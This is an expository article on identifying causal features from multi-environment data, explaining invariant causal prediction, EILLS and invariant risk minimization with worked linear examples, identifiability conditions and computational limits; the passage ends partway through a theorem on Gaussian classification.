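# Identifying causal features from data gathered in several environments: linearity assumptions and the number and variety of environments needed

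## Environments, causes and stable predictions

Predictors often perform well on data from the hospitals, cameras or countries that supplied their training set and badly on data from elsewhere. Invariant prediction, an approach in statistics and machine learning, tries to address this problem by keeping only the features whose relation to the quantity of interest is the same in every source. The hope is that these features are causes of that quantity and will still predict it in new places. This can fail if the data do not single out the stable features, or if those features are not causes.

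Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the standard illustration, a thought experiment about telling cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network can reach a low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, but it then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach. If the photographs come from two countries, pasture might appear in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. The association between cows and grass then differs between the countries, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Shuffling the two collections together discards this evidence about which feature is stable.

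Real classifiers have similar trouble. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained one on wildlife camera pictures from ten locations. Its error was 19% on new pictures from those locations and 41% on pictures from other locations. Cropping every picture to the animal lowered these errors to 8% and 20%, so the surrounding scene probably explains only part of the gap. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that more recent image encoders, trained on pictures paired with text, still link objects to their backgrounds. It also warns of false links between diseases and particular scanners in medical imaging.

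### The basic terms

An environment, often called a "domain" in machine-learning papers, is one source or condition of data. Each environment has its own joint distribution of the inputs and the target, Y, which is the quantity to predict. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the example of data from ten countries. Those ten are the observed environments, the other countries of the world are unobserved ones, and the predictor has to work in both.

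A structural equation model has one equation per variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. A causal feature is a direct cause of the target in the assumed model. It may be a column in a dataset, or it may be hidden in the input, as an animal's shape is hidden in pixels. The mixing function is the function that turns hidden features into the observed input.

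An intervention creates a new environment by changing one or more of the equations or their noise. It can fix a variable at a chosen value, or only shift or rescale its noise. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) use an espresso machine to show why the direction of an equation matters. The machine's barometer reading predicts the boiler pressure well, but breaking the barometer and forcing its reading to zero does not change the pressure.

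An invariant feature has the same relation to the target, Y, in every environment considered. Some authors require the whole distribution of Y given the feature to stay the same, while others require only its average to do so. A feature whose relation to Y changes between environments is environment-dependent. Many papers call such features "spurious", but *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids the word because a feature caused by the target has a genuine correlation with it, even when the strength of that correlation varies.

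### A cause, an effect and two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues work through a model with three equations:

- X1 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s.
- Y = X1 + Gaussian noise of variance s.
- X2 = Y + Gaussian noise of variance 1.

X1 is a cause of the target, and X2 is an effect of it, like the barometer. Training uses two environments, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20.

A least-squares regression of Y on X1 alone gives X1 a weight of 1 in both environments. A regression on both variables gives X1 the weight 1/(s+1) and X2 the weight s/(s+1). X1 and X2 both act as noisy readings of Y, with error variances of s and 1 respectively, and the best combination weights each reading in proportion to the inverse of its error variance. These weights differ between the environments because s does. The weight in a regression on X2 alone also changes, from 0.952 in one environment to 0.976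 in the other.

| Predictor | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Error at s = 10 | Error at s = 20 | Error at s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Both, fitted at s = 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Both, fitted at s = 20 | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Both, fitted to the pooled data | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

(The errors are mean squared errors with unlimited data.)

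Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on the pooled data. Every variance and covariance in this model is a multiple of s plus a constant, which may be zero, so an equal mix of the two environments behaves like a single environment with s = 15. The pooled weights are therefore 1/16 on the cause and 15/16 on the effect.

Worst-case training, which minimizes the larger of the two environments' errors, is not a remedy here. The error grows with s whatever the weights are, so the larger error is always the one at s = 20, and the procedure returns the weights that best fit that environment. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, a solution to this kind of worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. In the example, minimizing any such average gives X2 a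 weight between 0.909 and 0.952.

Both procedures are right to use X2 if future data resemble the training data. Dropping it would multiply the error by more than ten in the first environment and by about twenty in the second, so guarding against the worst of these two environments also favours X2. The weight on X2 does harm only when conditions change. At s = 0.1, the pooled predictor's error is almost nine times that of X1 alone. If an intervention sets X2 to 1,000,000, the pooled predictor puts Y at about 937,500 regardless of its actual value, and the squared error is close to 900 billion. The predictor that uses X1 alone does as well as before. Because X2 could take a value of any size, only a predictor that gives it no weight has a bounded error across all such environments. Bühlmann states that, in linear models, the causal weights minimize the worst-case squared error over all environments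 that leave the target's own equation unchanged, however large the other changes are.

Pooling can work better than this. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, study a variant in which all the noise variances stay at 1 and each environment adds its own constant shift to X2. If v is the variance of that shift across environments, the pooled regression gives X1 the weight (1+v)/(2+v) and X2 the weight 1/(2+v). With no shift, both weights are one half, and at v = 98 they are 0.99 and 0.01. Ordinary regression therefore gets close to the causal answer when the training environments differ enough, but it can still predict poorly if future shifts are larger than those in training.

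### Why causes are stable, and why stable features need not be causes

Suppose the environments differ in how X1 arises or in how X2 responds, but nothing intervenes on the target, Y. The equation for Y and the distribution of its noise are then the same in every environment. Given the values of the direct causes, the distribution of Y depends only on that equation and noise, so the direct causes have a stable relation to Y. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

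The argument needs all of its conditions, but the two-variable example does not fully meet one of them, because s is also the variance of the noise in Y. Given X1, the average of Y is the same in both environments but its spread differs. Arjovsky and colleagues count such environments as valid, provided the spread stays within a finite range. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, require the whole noise distribution to stay fixed, which excludes this example.

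The set of causes also has to be complete. Suppose Y = X1 + U + noise, where U is unmeasured and equals c times X1 on average, with c differing by country. The regression of Y on X1 then has slope 1 + c, which varies between countries even though the mechanism behind Y does not. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes the general problem that a true cause can be environment-dependent in the observed data because another cause is missing from the data.

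The idea that causal relationships remain stable across environments is old. Peters and colleagues instead inferred causes from stability with invariant causal prediction, which tests sets of observed variables for a stable relation to the target. Arjovsky and colleagues extended the idea to raw inputs such as pixels with invariant risk minimization, which seeks a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment.

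A small change to the example shows how the reverse step can go wrong. Suppose the noise in Y has variance 1 in every environment, and the environments differ only in the variance of X1. The regression on X1 alone is still stable. But the regression on X1 and X2 together is now stable too, with weights of one half each and the same spread around the prediction in every environment. This happens even though X2 is an effect of Y, because none of the environments changes the equation for X2 or the noise in Y. Adding an environment in which X2 is held constant would make the joint regression unstable but leave the regression on X1 alone stable.

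Pfister and colleagues prove a general form of this. The best stable predictor uses a set of variables that contains the direct causes of the target and may also contain direct effects that no environment intervenes on, along with the other causes of those effects. The set shrinks to the direct causes only with enough interventions, for instance on every variable other than the target. The extra variables lower the prediction error without any loss of stability, as long as future environments don't intervene on those effects either. However, the extra variables are misleading for someone who wants to know what to change in order to change Y.

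Horvath's epigenetic clock estimates age from chemical marks on DNA, and its training data span many tissues. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) suggests that this encourages the use of marks whose relation to age is fairly stable across tissues, and warns against treating the resulting robustness as proof of causation. The mistake would be obvious in this case, because the marks on a person's DNA do not cause their date of birth.

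In image classification, the causal direction is less clear. An animal's shape could cause the label "cow", or being a cow could cause the shape. Rosenfeld and colleagues write their model with the label producing the invariant features, but note that the same equations can be read the other way round. The choice makes no difference for their purpose, which is prediction in new environments.

### Too few environments or too few samples

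A quantity is identifiable if, given the assumptions, knowing the exact distribution of each observed environment would determine it uniquely. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first formally distinguishing, in 1949, the imprecision of finite samples from the uncertainty that would remain if the distribution were known exactly. More data of the same kind reduces only the imprecision.

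With unlimited data from only the s = 10 environment of the original example, the true model fits perfectly, but so does another model. In that model, X2 is Gaussian with variance 21, Y is 0.952 times X2 plus noise of variance 0.952, and X1 is half of Y plus noise of variance 5. The second model makes X2 a cause of Y and X1 an effect, yet the two models agree on every correlation, so more samples from this environment would not distinguish them.

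The second environment rules out the reversed model if the weights in the target's equation must stay fixed, because that model's weight on X2 would have to change from 0.952 to 0.976. A third model still fits both environments. In it, Y has no observed cause, X1 and X2 are both effects of Y, and the average of Y is always zero. Only the noise in Y changes, which the example permits. Excluding this model requires a different kind of environment, such as one that shifts the average of X1 to 5. In the true model, the average of Y would also move to 5, whereas in the third model an intervention on X1 could not affect Y. Another environment that only set s to 30 would have given the analyst no new information, so the way the environments differ matters as well as their number.

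Sampling error can also hide real differences between environments. The weight on X2 differs by 0.043 between the two training environments. With 100 samples from each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.036, so an analyst could easily miss the change. With 10,000 samples from each, the standard error falls to 0.0036 and the change is clear. Peters and colleagues point out that merging environments increases statistical power because each remaining group is larger, but fewer causes can be identified because there are fewer contrasts between environments. With only one environment, their method identifies none.

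Theoretical work usually assumes there is no sampling error. Rosenfeld and colleagues, for example, assume infinite samples from each environment, so that any failure is due to the method. A method's environment complexity is the number of training environments it needs, under this assumption, to find the invariant predictor.

The example was easy because its variables were observed, its equations were linear and there were few candidate models. Without those advantages, whether to believe a claim to have found causal features depends on the answers to three questions. What structure does the claim assume in the equations and the mixing function? How many environments does it need under that structure, and how must they differ? Can anyone check from the data that the structure holds and the environments are varied enough?

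## Testing sets of observed variables for a stable relation

When the candidate causes are columns in a table, such as the activity levels of genes, the true causes form one of a finite number of subsets of the columns. An analyst with the same table from several environments can test the subsets one by one. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, does this under a linear model:

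Y = constant + w·X + noise

Here X stands for all the columns and w for their weights, many of which may be zero. The weights and the noise distribution must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the columns with non-zero weights. The columns can have any distribution, and the analyst does not need to know which of them changed between environments, or how. In a linear structural equation model, the direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption as long as no environment intervenes on Y.

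The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of columns, including the empty one, regress Y on the subset. Test whether the weights and the distribution of the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values) are the same in every environment.
2. Keep each subset that the test does not reject at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report only the columns that all the kept subsets have in common.

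The last step is necessary because several subsets usually pass, and the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### An example with three environments

Let Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + noise, where X1 and both noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1. This is the baseline environment. In a second environment, "wide X1", the variance of X1 is 4. In a third, "noisy X2", the noise in X2 has variance 4 and everything else matches the baseline. With unlimited data, the four possible regressions give these results:

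| Variables used | Baseline | Wide X1 | Noisy X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual variance 2 | residual variance 5 | residual variance 2 |
| X1 | weight 1, residual variance 1 | weight 1, residual variance 1 | weight 1, residual variance 1 |
| X2 | weight 0.67, residual variance 0.67 | weight 0.83, residual variance 0.83 | weight 0.33, residual variance 1.33 |
| X1 and X2 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | weights 0.8 and 0.2, residual variance 0.8 |

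Suppose the analyst has data from the baseline and wide X1 environments. The test rejects the empty set because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, and it rejects {X2} because the weight on X2 changes. {X1} and {X1, X2} both pass. Their intersection is {X1}, so ICP gives the right answer even though {X1, X2} includes X2, an effect of Y.

The baseline and noisy X2 environments are less useful together. The test rejects both sets that contain X2, but the distribution of Y is the same in both environments, so the empty set passes along with {X1}. The intersection of these two sets is empty, so ICP reports no causes. This result is justified because another model fits both environments exactly. In that model, Y has no observed cause and has variance 2, and X1 is an effect of Y, equal to half of Y plus noise of variance 0.5.

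With all three environments, only {X1} passes. The baseline is unnecessary, because the relation already differs between the wide X1 and noisy X2 environments for every set except {X1}. Two environments that differ in two ways can therefore rule out the same sets as three that differ in one way at a time.

### The guarantee against false causal claims

Peters and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if the linear model holds and each test rejects a stable set with probability at most α, then the columns ICP reports all belong to the true set with probability at least 1 − α. The test keeps the true set with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the intersection of the kept subsets contains only columns from the true set. Errors on the other subsets cannot invalidate this guarantee, so the analyst does not need to correct for testing many subsets. For the weights, the method takes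 the union of the confidence regions from all the kept subsets, which covers the true weights with probability at least 1 − 2α.

The guarantee holds for any collection of environments, even a useless one, in which case the output is usually empty. Peters and colleagues checked it on simulated data from 100 randomly chosen linear Gaussian settings, with 1,000 datasets in each. ICP kept the rate of false claims within the intended 5%, whereas every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. ICP did less well at finding the complete set of causes. It was the best method for this in 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise.

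### Which interventions reveal all the causes

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which ICP, with unlimited data, reports every direct cause. The model must be linear with Gaussian noise, and one environment must be free of interventions. The others can come from any one of these kinds of intervention:

- **Fixed values.** The intervention sets a variable to a constant that differs from its baseline mean. Every variable except Y needs an environment in which it is the only one fixed.
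- **Changed noise.** The intervention rescales a variable's noise so that its variance changes, or adds a shift that is random or has a non-zero mean. Again, every variable except Y needs an environment to itself.
- **Changed noise in all variables at once.** A single second environment rescales or shifts the noise of every variable except Y, each by its own independent random amount from a continuous distribution. The weights in those variables' equations may change too.

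With p candidate variables, interventions on one variable at a time therefore take p + 1 environments, while simultaneous noise interventions take two.

Peters and colleagues show that the theorem fails without the condition that a fixed value must differ from the baseline mean. Let Y = A + B + noise, where A is noise with mean zero, B = −A + noise, and the noise terms of A and B have the same distribution. In the baseline, A cancels out of Y, leaving only the noise of B and Y. Fixing A at 0 doesn't change Y. Fixing B at 0 leaves Y equal to A plus noise, which has the same distribution as before. The empty set therefore passes the test, and ICP identifies no causes even though the experimenter has intervened on both.

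Their other counterexample concerns tests that compare only weights and residual variances. Suppose Y = X + noise, and the second environment multiplies X by a random factor whose square averages 1. This changes the shape of X's distribution but not its variance, so the variance of Y stays the same and the empty set passes the test, even though X is a cause of Y. A test that compared whole distributions could reject the empty set.

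Both counterexamples depend on exact coincidences. If the model's parameters come from a continuous distribution, such coincidences have probability zero, and a single well-placed intervention can be enough. The "youngest" direct cause of Y is one with no directed path to any other direct cause. Theorem 3 requires every other direct cause of Y to be a direct cause of the youngest one. Under this condition, a baseline environment and one with an intervention on the youngest cause identify all the direct causes with probability one, even if the analyst does not know which variable the intervention affected.

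Roughly speaking, this is because a set that omits the youngest cause lacks the variable whose behaviour changed, so its relation to Y changes. A set that includes the youngest cause but omits another also fails, because the youngest cause partly stands in for the missing one in the regression, and the intervention changes how closely the two are related. Every set that passes therefore contains all the causes.

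Wide X1 is a simple case of this theorem, because X1 is the only cause of Y. Noisy X2 is an intervention on an effect, which can only rule out that effect. An intervention on a variable unrelated to all the others would be useless.

### Where linearity and Gaussian noise enter

The guarantee needs only a valid test of stability, so the assumptions of linearity and Gaussian noise come from the choice of test. Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The first fits the regression on all environments but one, predicts Y in the remaining environment, and compares the size of the errors with an F distribution. This comparison is exact only for Gaussian noise, although rank tests could replace it. The second is a faster approximation that fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of the residuals between environments.

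A wrong assumption of linearity can make the test reject the true causes. Suppose Y = X1² + noise, where X1 is Gaussian with variance 1 and has mean 0 in one environment and mean 1 in another. The best linear slope is 0 in the first and 2 in the second, so a linear test rejects {X1} even though the mechanism behind Y is the same. If the test rejects every other set as well, ICP returns no variables, which is unhelpful but not false. If a set containing a non-cause passes instead, ICP may wrongly report that variable as a direct cause. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the output still contains only direct or indirect causes of Y with high probability. Versions of ICP for nonlinear models avoid the problem but need harder tests.

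If X and Y have a hidden common cause, regression gives biased weights even for the right variables. When the environments change X but not the hidden variable's distribution, Peters and colleagues instead look for any weights w that give Y − w·X the same distribution in every environment. The guarantee against false claims still holds. Two environments can also identify the weights completely if the second adds independent random variation to X in every direction, because that variation drops out of Y − w·X only when w is correct. A brute-force search over possible weights takes time exponential in the number of variables.

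ICP can also allow for a few interventions on Y. If the analyst assumes that at most V environments contain such an intervention, ICP can keep any set that is stable across all but V environments.

### Which sets pass the test

Patel (2026) shows in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* which sets pass when the test compares the whole distribution of Y given the set. Under two conditions on the environments, a set passes exactly when it contains every direct cause of Y and none of Y's descendants (the variables that Y affects directly or through others). Adding an unrelated column or a cause of X1 to a passing set does not make it fail. The direct causes are therefore the unique smallest passing set and the intersection of all passing sets.

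Other authors often combine the two conditions into a single demand for "sufficiently diverse" environments. Patel separates them because either can fail without the other:

- **Parent activation:** every set that lacks a direct cause has a different relation to Y in at least two environments.
- **Descendant activation:** every set that contains a descendant of Y has a different relation to Y in at least two environments.

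The baseline and noisy X2 environments satisfy descendant activation but not parent activation, so the empty set passes and ICP identifies no causal features. The baseline and wide X1 environments satisfy parent activation but not descendant activation, so {X1, X2} passes. This doesn't change the intersection, but a method that chose the best predictor among the passing sets would wrongly include X2.

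Intervening on every cause does not ensure parent activation. If Y levels off when its inputs are large, a big shift in one cause can push Y onto the flat part of the curve, where shifts in the other causes have no visible effect. Patel notes that an analyst cannot use the data to rule out such cancellations.

Patel's simulations also suggest that valid tests are harder to build than the theory implies. Strong interventions help separate stable sets from unstable ones, but they also move the environments into different regions of the input space, which makes it hard to tell a change in the relation from a change in the inputs. On linear data, a test that grouped samples by their predicted value rejected the true causes in 49% of runs, against an intended 5%. An established test, the generalised covariance measure, rejected them in every run. Patel's adopted design had error rates between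 6% and 9%, but it rejected a set consisting of the true causes and one effect in only 28% of runs.

These errors matter because ICP's guarantee assumes a valid test. With 1,000 candidate variables, four true causes and a sample size of 1,000, the intersection contained 0.38 false causes per run on average, because the test sometimes rejected the true set. At a sample size of 2,000 it contained none, but recovered only 41% of the true causes. Reporting the smallest passing set instead recovered 53%, with 0.62 false causes per run. These figures are rough because each sample size had only eight runs.

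### Choosing the most predictive stable set

ICP often reports few causes or none. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, propose a method (EILLS) that always returns one set of weights. It chooses the w that minimizes

Σₑ E[(Y − w·X)²] + γ Σₑ Σⱼ (E[(Y − w·X) Xⱼ])²,

where e runs over the environments, j runs only over the variables with non-zero weights, and all variables have mean zero.

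The first term is the ordinary squared error, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. For each variable in use and each environment, the penalty adds the squared covariance between that variable and the prediction error. Least squares makes these covariances zero, so the penalty is zero only when the same weights are the least-squares solution for the variables in use in every environment. The penalty must exempt unused variables because the causal predictor's error is correlated with the effects of Y, which it does not use. Setting every weight to zero would also remove the penalty, but the squared error term discourages this.

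With a large enough γ, EILLS in effect picks the stable set that predicts best, whereas ICP reports the variables common to all stable sets, so the two can disagree on the same data. With the baseline and noisy-X2 environments, the empty set and {X1} both have zero penalty, and {X1} predicts better. Once γ exceeds about 1.94, EILLS returns X1 alone, while ICP reports no variables. With the baseline and wide-X1 environments, weights of one half on each variable are stable and predict better than X1 alone. EILLS returns those weights for every γ, while ICP correctly reports only X1.

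Fan and colleagues' identification condition excludes the case that EILLS gets wrong. They call a variable spurious if its covariance with the noise in Y, summed over the environments, is not zero. The condition requires every set that contains a spurious variable to have different least-squares weights in at least two environments. If Gaussian data violate this, some set with a spurious variable predicts Y as consistently as the true causes do, and linear relations cannot show which set is right. Fan and colleagues therefore describe the condition as close to the weakest possible.

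The condition also determines how many environments EILLS needs. When there are spurious variables, it needs at least two. Two can be enough for any number of variables if the second environment changes the relation between Y and every set that contains a spurious variable. If each new environment disturbs only one effect of Y, the analyst may need an additional environment for each effect.

The data cannot confirm that the condition holds. Data from the baseline and noisy X2 environments also fit the model in which X1 is an effect of Y, and EILLS would wrongly return X1 in that case too. The condition excludes that model by assuming that no effect of Y keeps a stable relation to Y. ICP does not make this assumption, so it reports nothing from these two environments.

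The condition can also fail by coincidence. In an example from Fan and colleagues, X1 has variance 0.5, Y = X1 + noise of variance 0.5, and X2 = sY + noise of variance 1. If s is 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other, the slope of Y on X2 is 0.4 in both, so {X2} is as stable as {X1}. The two sets also have the same total squared error. An ICP test would reject {X2}, because its residual variance falls from 0.8 to 0.2. EILLS cannot use that difference, because its model allows the spread of the noise in Y to vary between environments.

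Even when the condition holds, the environments may differ too little for the method to work well. The required γ grows with the average bias that the spurious variables cause, and shrinks as that bias varies more between environments. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of cows, usually on grass, and camels, usually on sand. A moderate γ is enough if the usual background appears in 90% of pictures in one environment and 60% in the other, or even in 51% and 53%. At 90% and 89%, the method needs a much larger γ and much more data.

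Fan and colleagues also tested EILLS on a simulated model with two environments and twelve variables, three of them causes of Y. In one run with 300 samples per environment, it kept all three causes and one harmless extra variable for any γ between 15 and 3,000. Above about 4,000, the penalty outweighed the squared error and the method began to drop causes. ICP failed to select the causes even with 1,000 samples per environment. Invariant risk minimization stayed close to the pooled regression, even though they chose its settings using the true answer.

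### Modelling the effects as well as the causes

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) approaches the same linear problem differently, by modelling the effects of Y explicitly. The model treats each variable as either a cause, with a single weight shared by all environments, or an effect, with a separate coefficient on Y in each environment. The method then computes the probability of each role given the data.

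Their conditions for identifying the causes resemble Patel's. Leaving out causes must leave a gap whose mean or variance differs between environments. Adding effects must bring in a combined signal about Y whose strength differs between environments. No mixture of effects may compensate exactly for missing causes. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, an environment that reverses the sign of every effect leaves the strength of the signal unchanged, yet it was very informative in their simulations. Three environments of 25 samples each, one of them with reversed signs, gave better results than two identical environments of 50 samples each.

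When the environments were identical, the method gave poor results at every sample size if Y had one true cause, but it could succeed if Y had two or three. This is possible because the model assumes that the causes are independent of each other. Two effects of Y would be correlated through Y, so two uncorrelated variables cannot both be effects.

In simulations without irrelevant variables (those with no relation to Y), the method recovered the exact set of causes more often than EILLS or ICP did, but the simulated data mostly followed the method's modelling assumptions, which probably helped. The method may include irrelevant variables among the causes, so Zhang and colleagues add a second selection step, such as the lasso, to remove them.

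### The cost of the search

Ten candidate variables have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. ICP can sometimes stop early, such as when the empty set passes, because the intersection must then be empty. But when there are causes to report, it has to go through all the subsets unless the analyst restricts the search. Peters and colleagues did so for yeast data on 6,170 genes, using a standard regression method to preselect ten possible causes for each target gene and then testing only sets of up to three. The guarantee then holds only if these restrictions don't exclude the true causes. EILLS has the same difficulty, because its penalty depends on which weights are exactly zero, and the algorithm Fan and colleagues use takes exponential time.

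Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that the difficulty is not specific to these algorithms. They assume two environments whose covariances are known exactly, so there is no sampling error. Even then, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same least-squares weights, not all zero, in both environments. An algorithm that always solved this problem in time polynomial in the number of variables would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

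The proof starts from 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives. A list of k clauses becomes a regression problem with 7k + 1 variables, one for each of the seven ways to satisfy each clause, plus one extra. In the first environment, the variables are uncorrelated and each has weight 1 in any regression. In the second, variables that represent contradictory choices are correlated in a way that changes those weights. The extra variable forces a stable set to include exactly one choice per clause. Each stable set then corresponds to exactly one solution of the 3SAT problem, so deciding whether a stable set exists is at least as hard as 3SAT.

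The problem remains hard even when the identification condition of EILLS holds, so a lack of identifiability is not the cause. The proof for this case uses a randomized translation, so a fast algorithm for the problem could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly with high probability, not with certainty. The problem is also hard under the stricter stability that ICP requires, and when each variable is correlated with only a few others.

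Even an approximate answer is hard to compute in the worst case. With d variables, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find weights with squared error below 1/(20d), relative to the size of Y, whenever a stable solution exists. A more complex construction raises this threshold to d^(−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, so the guaranteed error can shrink only very slowly as d grows.

These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular dataset may be much easier. Gu and colleagues describe an easier case, in which the causes are uncorrelated with each other in every environment and the EILLS condition holds. The analyst can then regress Y on one variable at a time and keep those whose slope is the same in every environment. Gu and colleagues build on this with an estimator that penalises each variable in the pooled regression in proportion to how much its slope varies between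 environments. As the penalty grows, the solution moves continuously from the pooled weights to the causal ones. When the causes are correlated, the estimator may have to examine larger groups of variables together, and the computation required rises towards that of the full search.

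## Causal features hidden in a linear mixture

ICP and EILLS choose among the columns of a table. A photograph can be turned into such a table, with one column per pixel, but pixels make poor candidate causes. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation happens between the real-world things a camera captures, such as an animal and the ground under it, not between pixels. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also consider ICP's assumptions unlikely to hold for pixels, though they might hold for hidden variables behind the picture. Searching through subsets of pixels would also be infeasible, because a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236 of them.

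A further obstacle is that each pixel can mix causal and environment-dependent features, and two pixels are enough to show the problem. Take the earlier model in which X1 causes Y, Y causes X2, and s is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Suppose the analyst sees only P1 = X1 + X2 and P2 = X1 − X2. The regression weights are then:

| Pixels used | Weights at s = 10 | Weights at s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
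| P1 | 0.588 | 0.594 |
| P2 | −0.909 | −0.952 |
| P1 and P2 | 0.5 and −0.409 | 0.5 and −0.452 |

None of these sets has stable weights. But the average of the two pixels equals X1, and a regression on that average has a weight of 1 in both environments. The analyst therefore has to search over infinitely many combinations of the inputs.

### The IRM objective

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns which combinations to use. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input X into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the word "classifier" for regression too.) If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, the objective is:

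minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier depends only on the average of Y given the features. The constraint therefore requires that average to be the same in every environment where those feature values occur. As in EILLS, the error term discourages the trivial solution of ignoring the whole input.

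When everything is linear and the loss is squared error, the constraint requires the prediction error in every environment to be uncorrelated with every feature that Φ extracts. EILLS imposes the same condition on the columns it selects, while IRM imposes it on learned combinations of columns and can therefore find the average of P1 and P2.

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, calls the practical problem "doubly underspecified" because the training data cover only some of the possible environments and include only finitely many examples from each. Lopez-Paz, who helped invent IRM, also describes the evidence that it beats ordinary training as limited. The theorems below assume unlimited examples, so they address only the shortage of environments. They also concern the exact constraint, which is hard to optimize, rather than IRMv1, the trainable version that replaces the constraint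 with a penalty.

### A guarantee for linear mixtures

Theorem 9 of the IRM paper gives conditions under which the constraint singles out the right predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that

Y = γ·Z1 + ε and X = S(Z1, Z2).

Z1 contains the hidden features with a stable relation to Y, and Z2 contains the other hidden features. The matrix S mixes them into d observed inputs and is the same in every environment. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. Z2 can be correlated with Z1 and ε, and those correlations can change between environments, as they would if Z2 were an effect of Y. Some linear function of the input must recover Z1 exactly.

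These assumptions are weaker than those of ICP's identification theorem in that the data need not be Gaussian, the environments can come from any kind of intervention, and there need not be a causal graph. But the linear equations exclude a lot. Kamath and colleagues point out that they rule out even a simple problem with a binary label and two binary inputs, because randomly flipping a sign is not the same as adding independent noise.

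The proof rests on counting dimensions. Let v be the weights that a candidate predictor puts on the d inputs, and let v* be the weights that give γ·Z1. For simplicity, suppose all variables have mean zero. In each environment, list the covariances between the inputs and the candidate's error:

qₑ = E[X(v·X − Y)] = E[XXᵀ](v − v*) − E[Xε].

The IRM constraint is Φqₑ = 0, so every qₑ must lie in the part of the input space that the representation Φ discards. If Φ has rank r, meaning it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs, the discarded part has d − r dimensions. If the vectors qₑ span more than d − r dimensions for every wrong candidate, they cannot all lie in the discarded part, so no wrong candidate satisfies the constraint.

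Each new environment adds a vector. If that vector points in a new direction, the representation has to discard that direction too, which removes one degree of freedom. Two random halves of the same dataset would give the same vector, so they would count as one environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues call their diversity condition "linear general position of degree r". It has two parts:

- There are more than d − r + d/r training environments.
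- For every v other than v*, the vectors qₑ span more than d − r dimensions.

The term d/r arises because the condition has to hold for all wrong predictors at once. If d = 50 and r = 5, the representation discards 45 dimensions. The vectors from 45 environments always fit into some 45-dimensional space. The vector from each further environment has to fit into the same space, which imposes five equations on v. Since v has 50 entries, some wrong predictor might satisfy the 50 equations from ten further environments, but in general none will satisfy the 55 equations from eleven. The theorem therefore requires more than 45 + 10 = 55 environments.

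Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, with this many environments, the covariance matrices that violate the condition form a set of measure zero, so the condition would hold with probability one if the matrices were drawn from a continuous distribution over all possible covariance matrices. But real environments may differ in much more restricted ways, such as in a single noise level.

A higher-rank representation needs fewer environments. With 50 inputs, the threshold is 99 environments at rank 1, 55 at rank 5 and 27 at rank 25. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the theorem does not relate the rank to the IRM objective, so a user cannot tell in advance which threshold will apply. They also note that Arjovsky and colleagues do not show what happens with fewer environments than the threshold.

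### A Gaussian model with a matching lower limit

Rosenfeld and colleagues answer that question for a classification problem. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and it generates two groups of hidden features:

- The invariant features are Gaussian with mean y·m and the same variance in every environment.
- The dₑ environment-dependent features are Gaussian with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ², where both μₑ and σₑ² can change between environments.

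The observed input is a fixed function of all the hidden features, and different feature values always give different inputs. In this section, that function is linear.

These equations can be read in either causal direction, so the invariant features may be effects of the label. Calling them causes requires a further assumption.

Their Theorem 5.1 describes what happens on either side of a threshold. E is the number of training environments.

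- **If E is greater than dₑ**, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the environment-dependent features.
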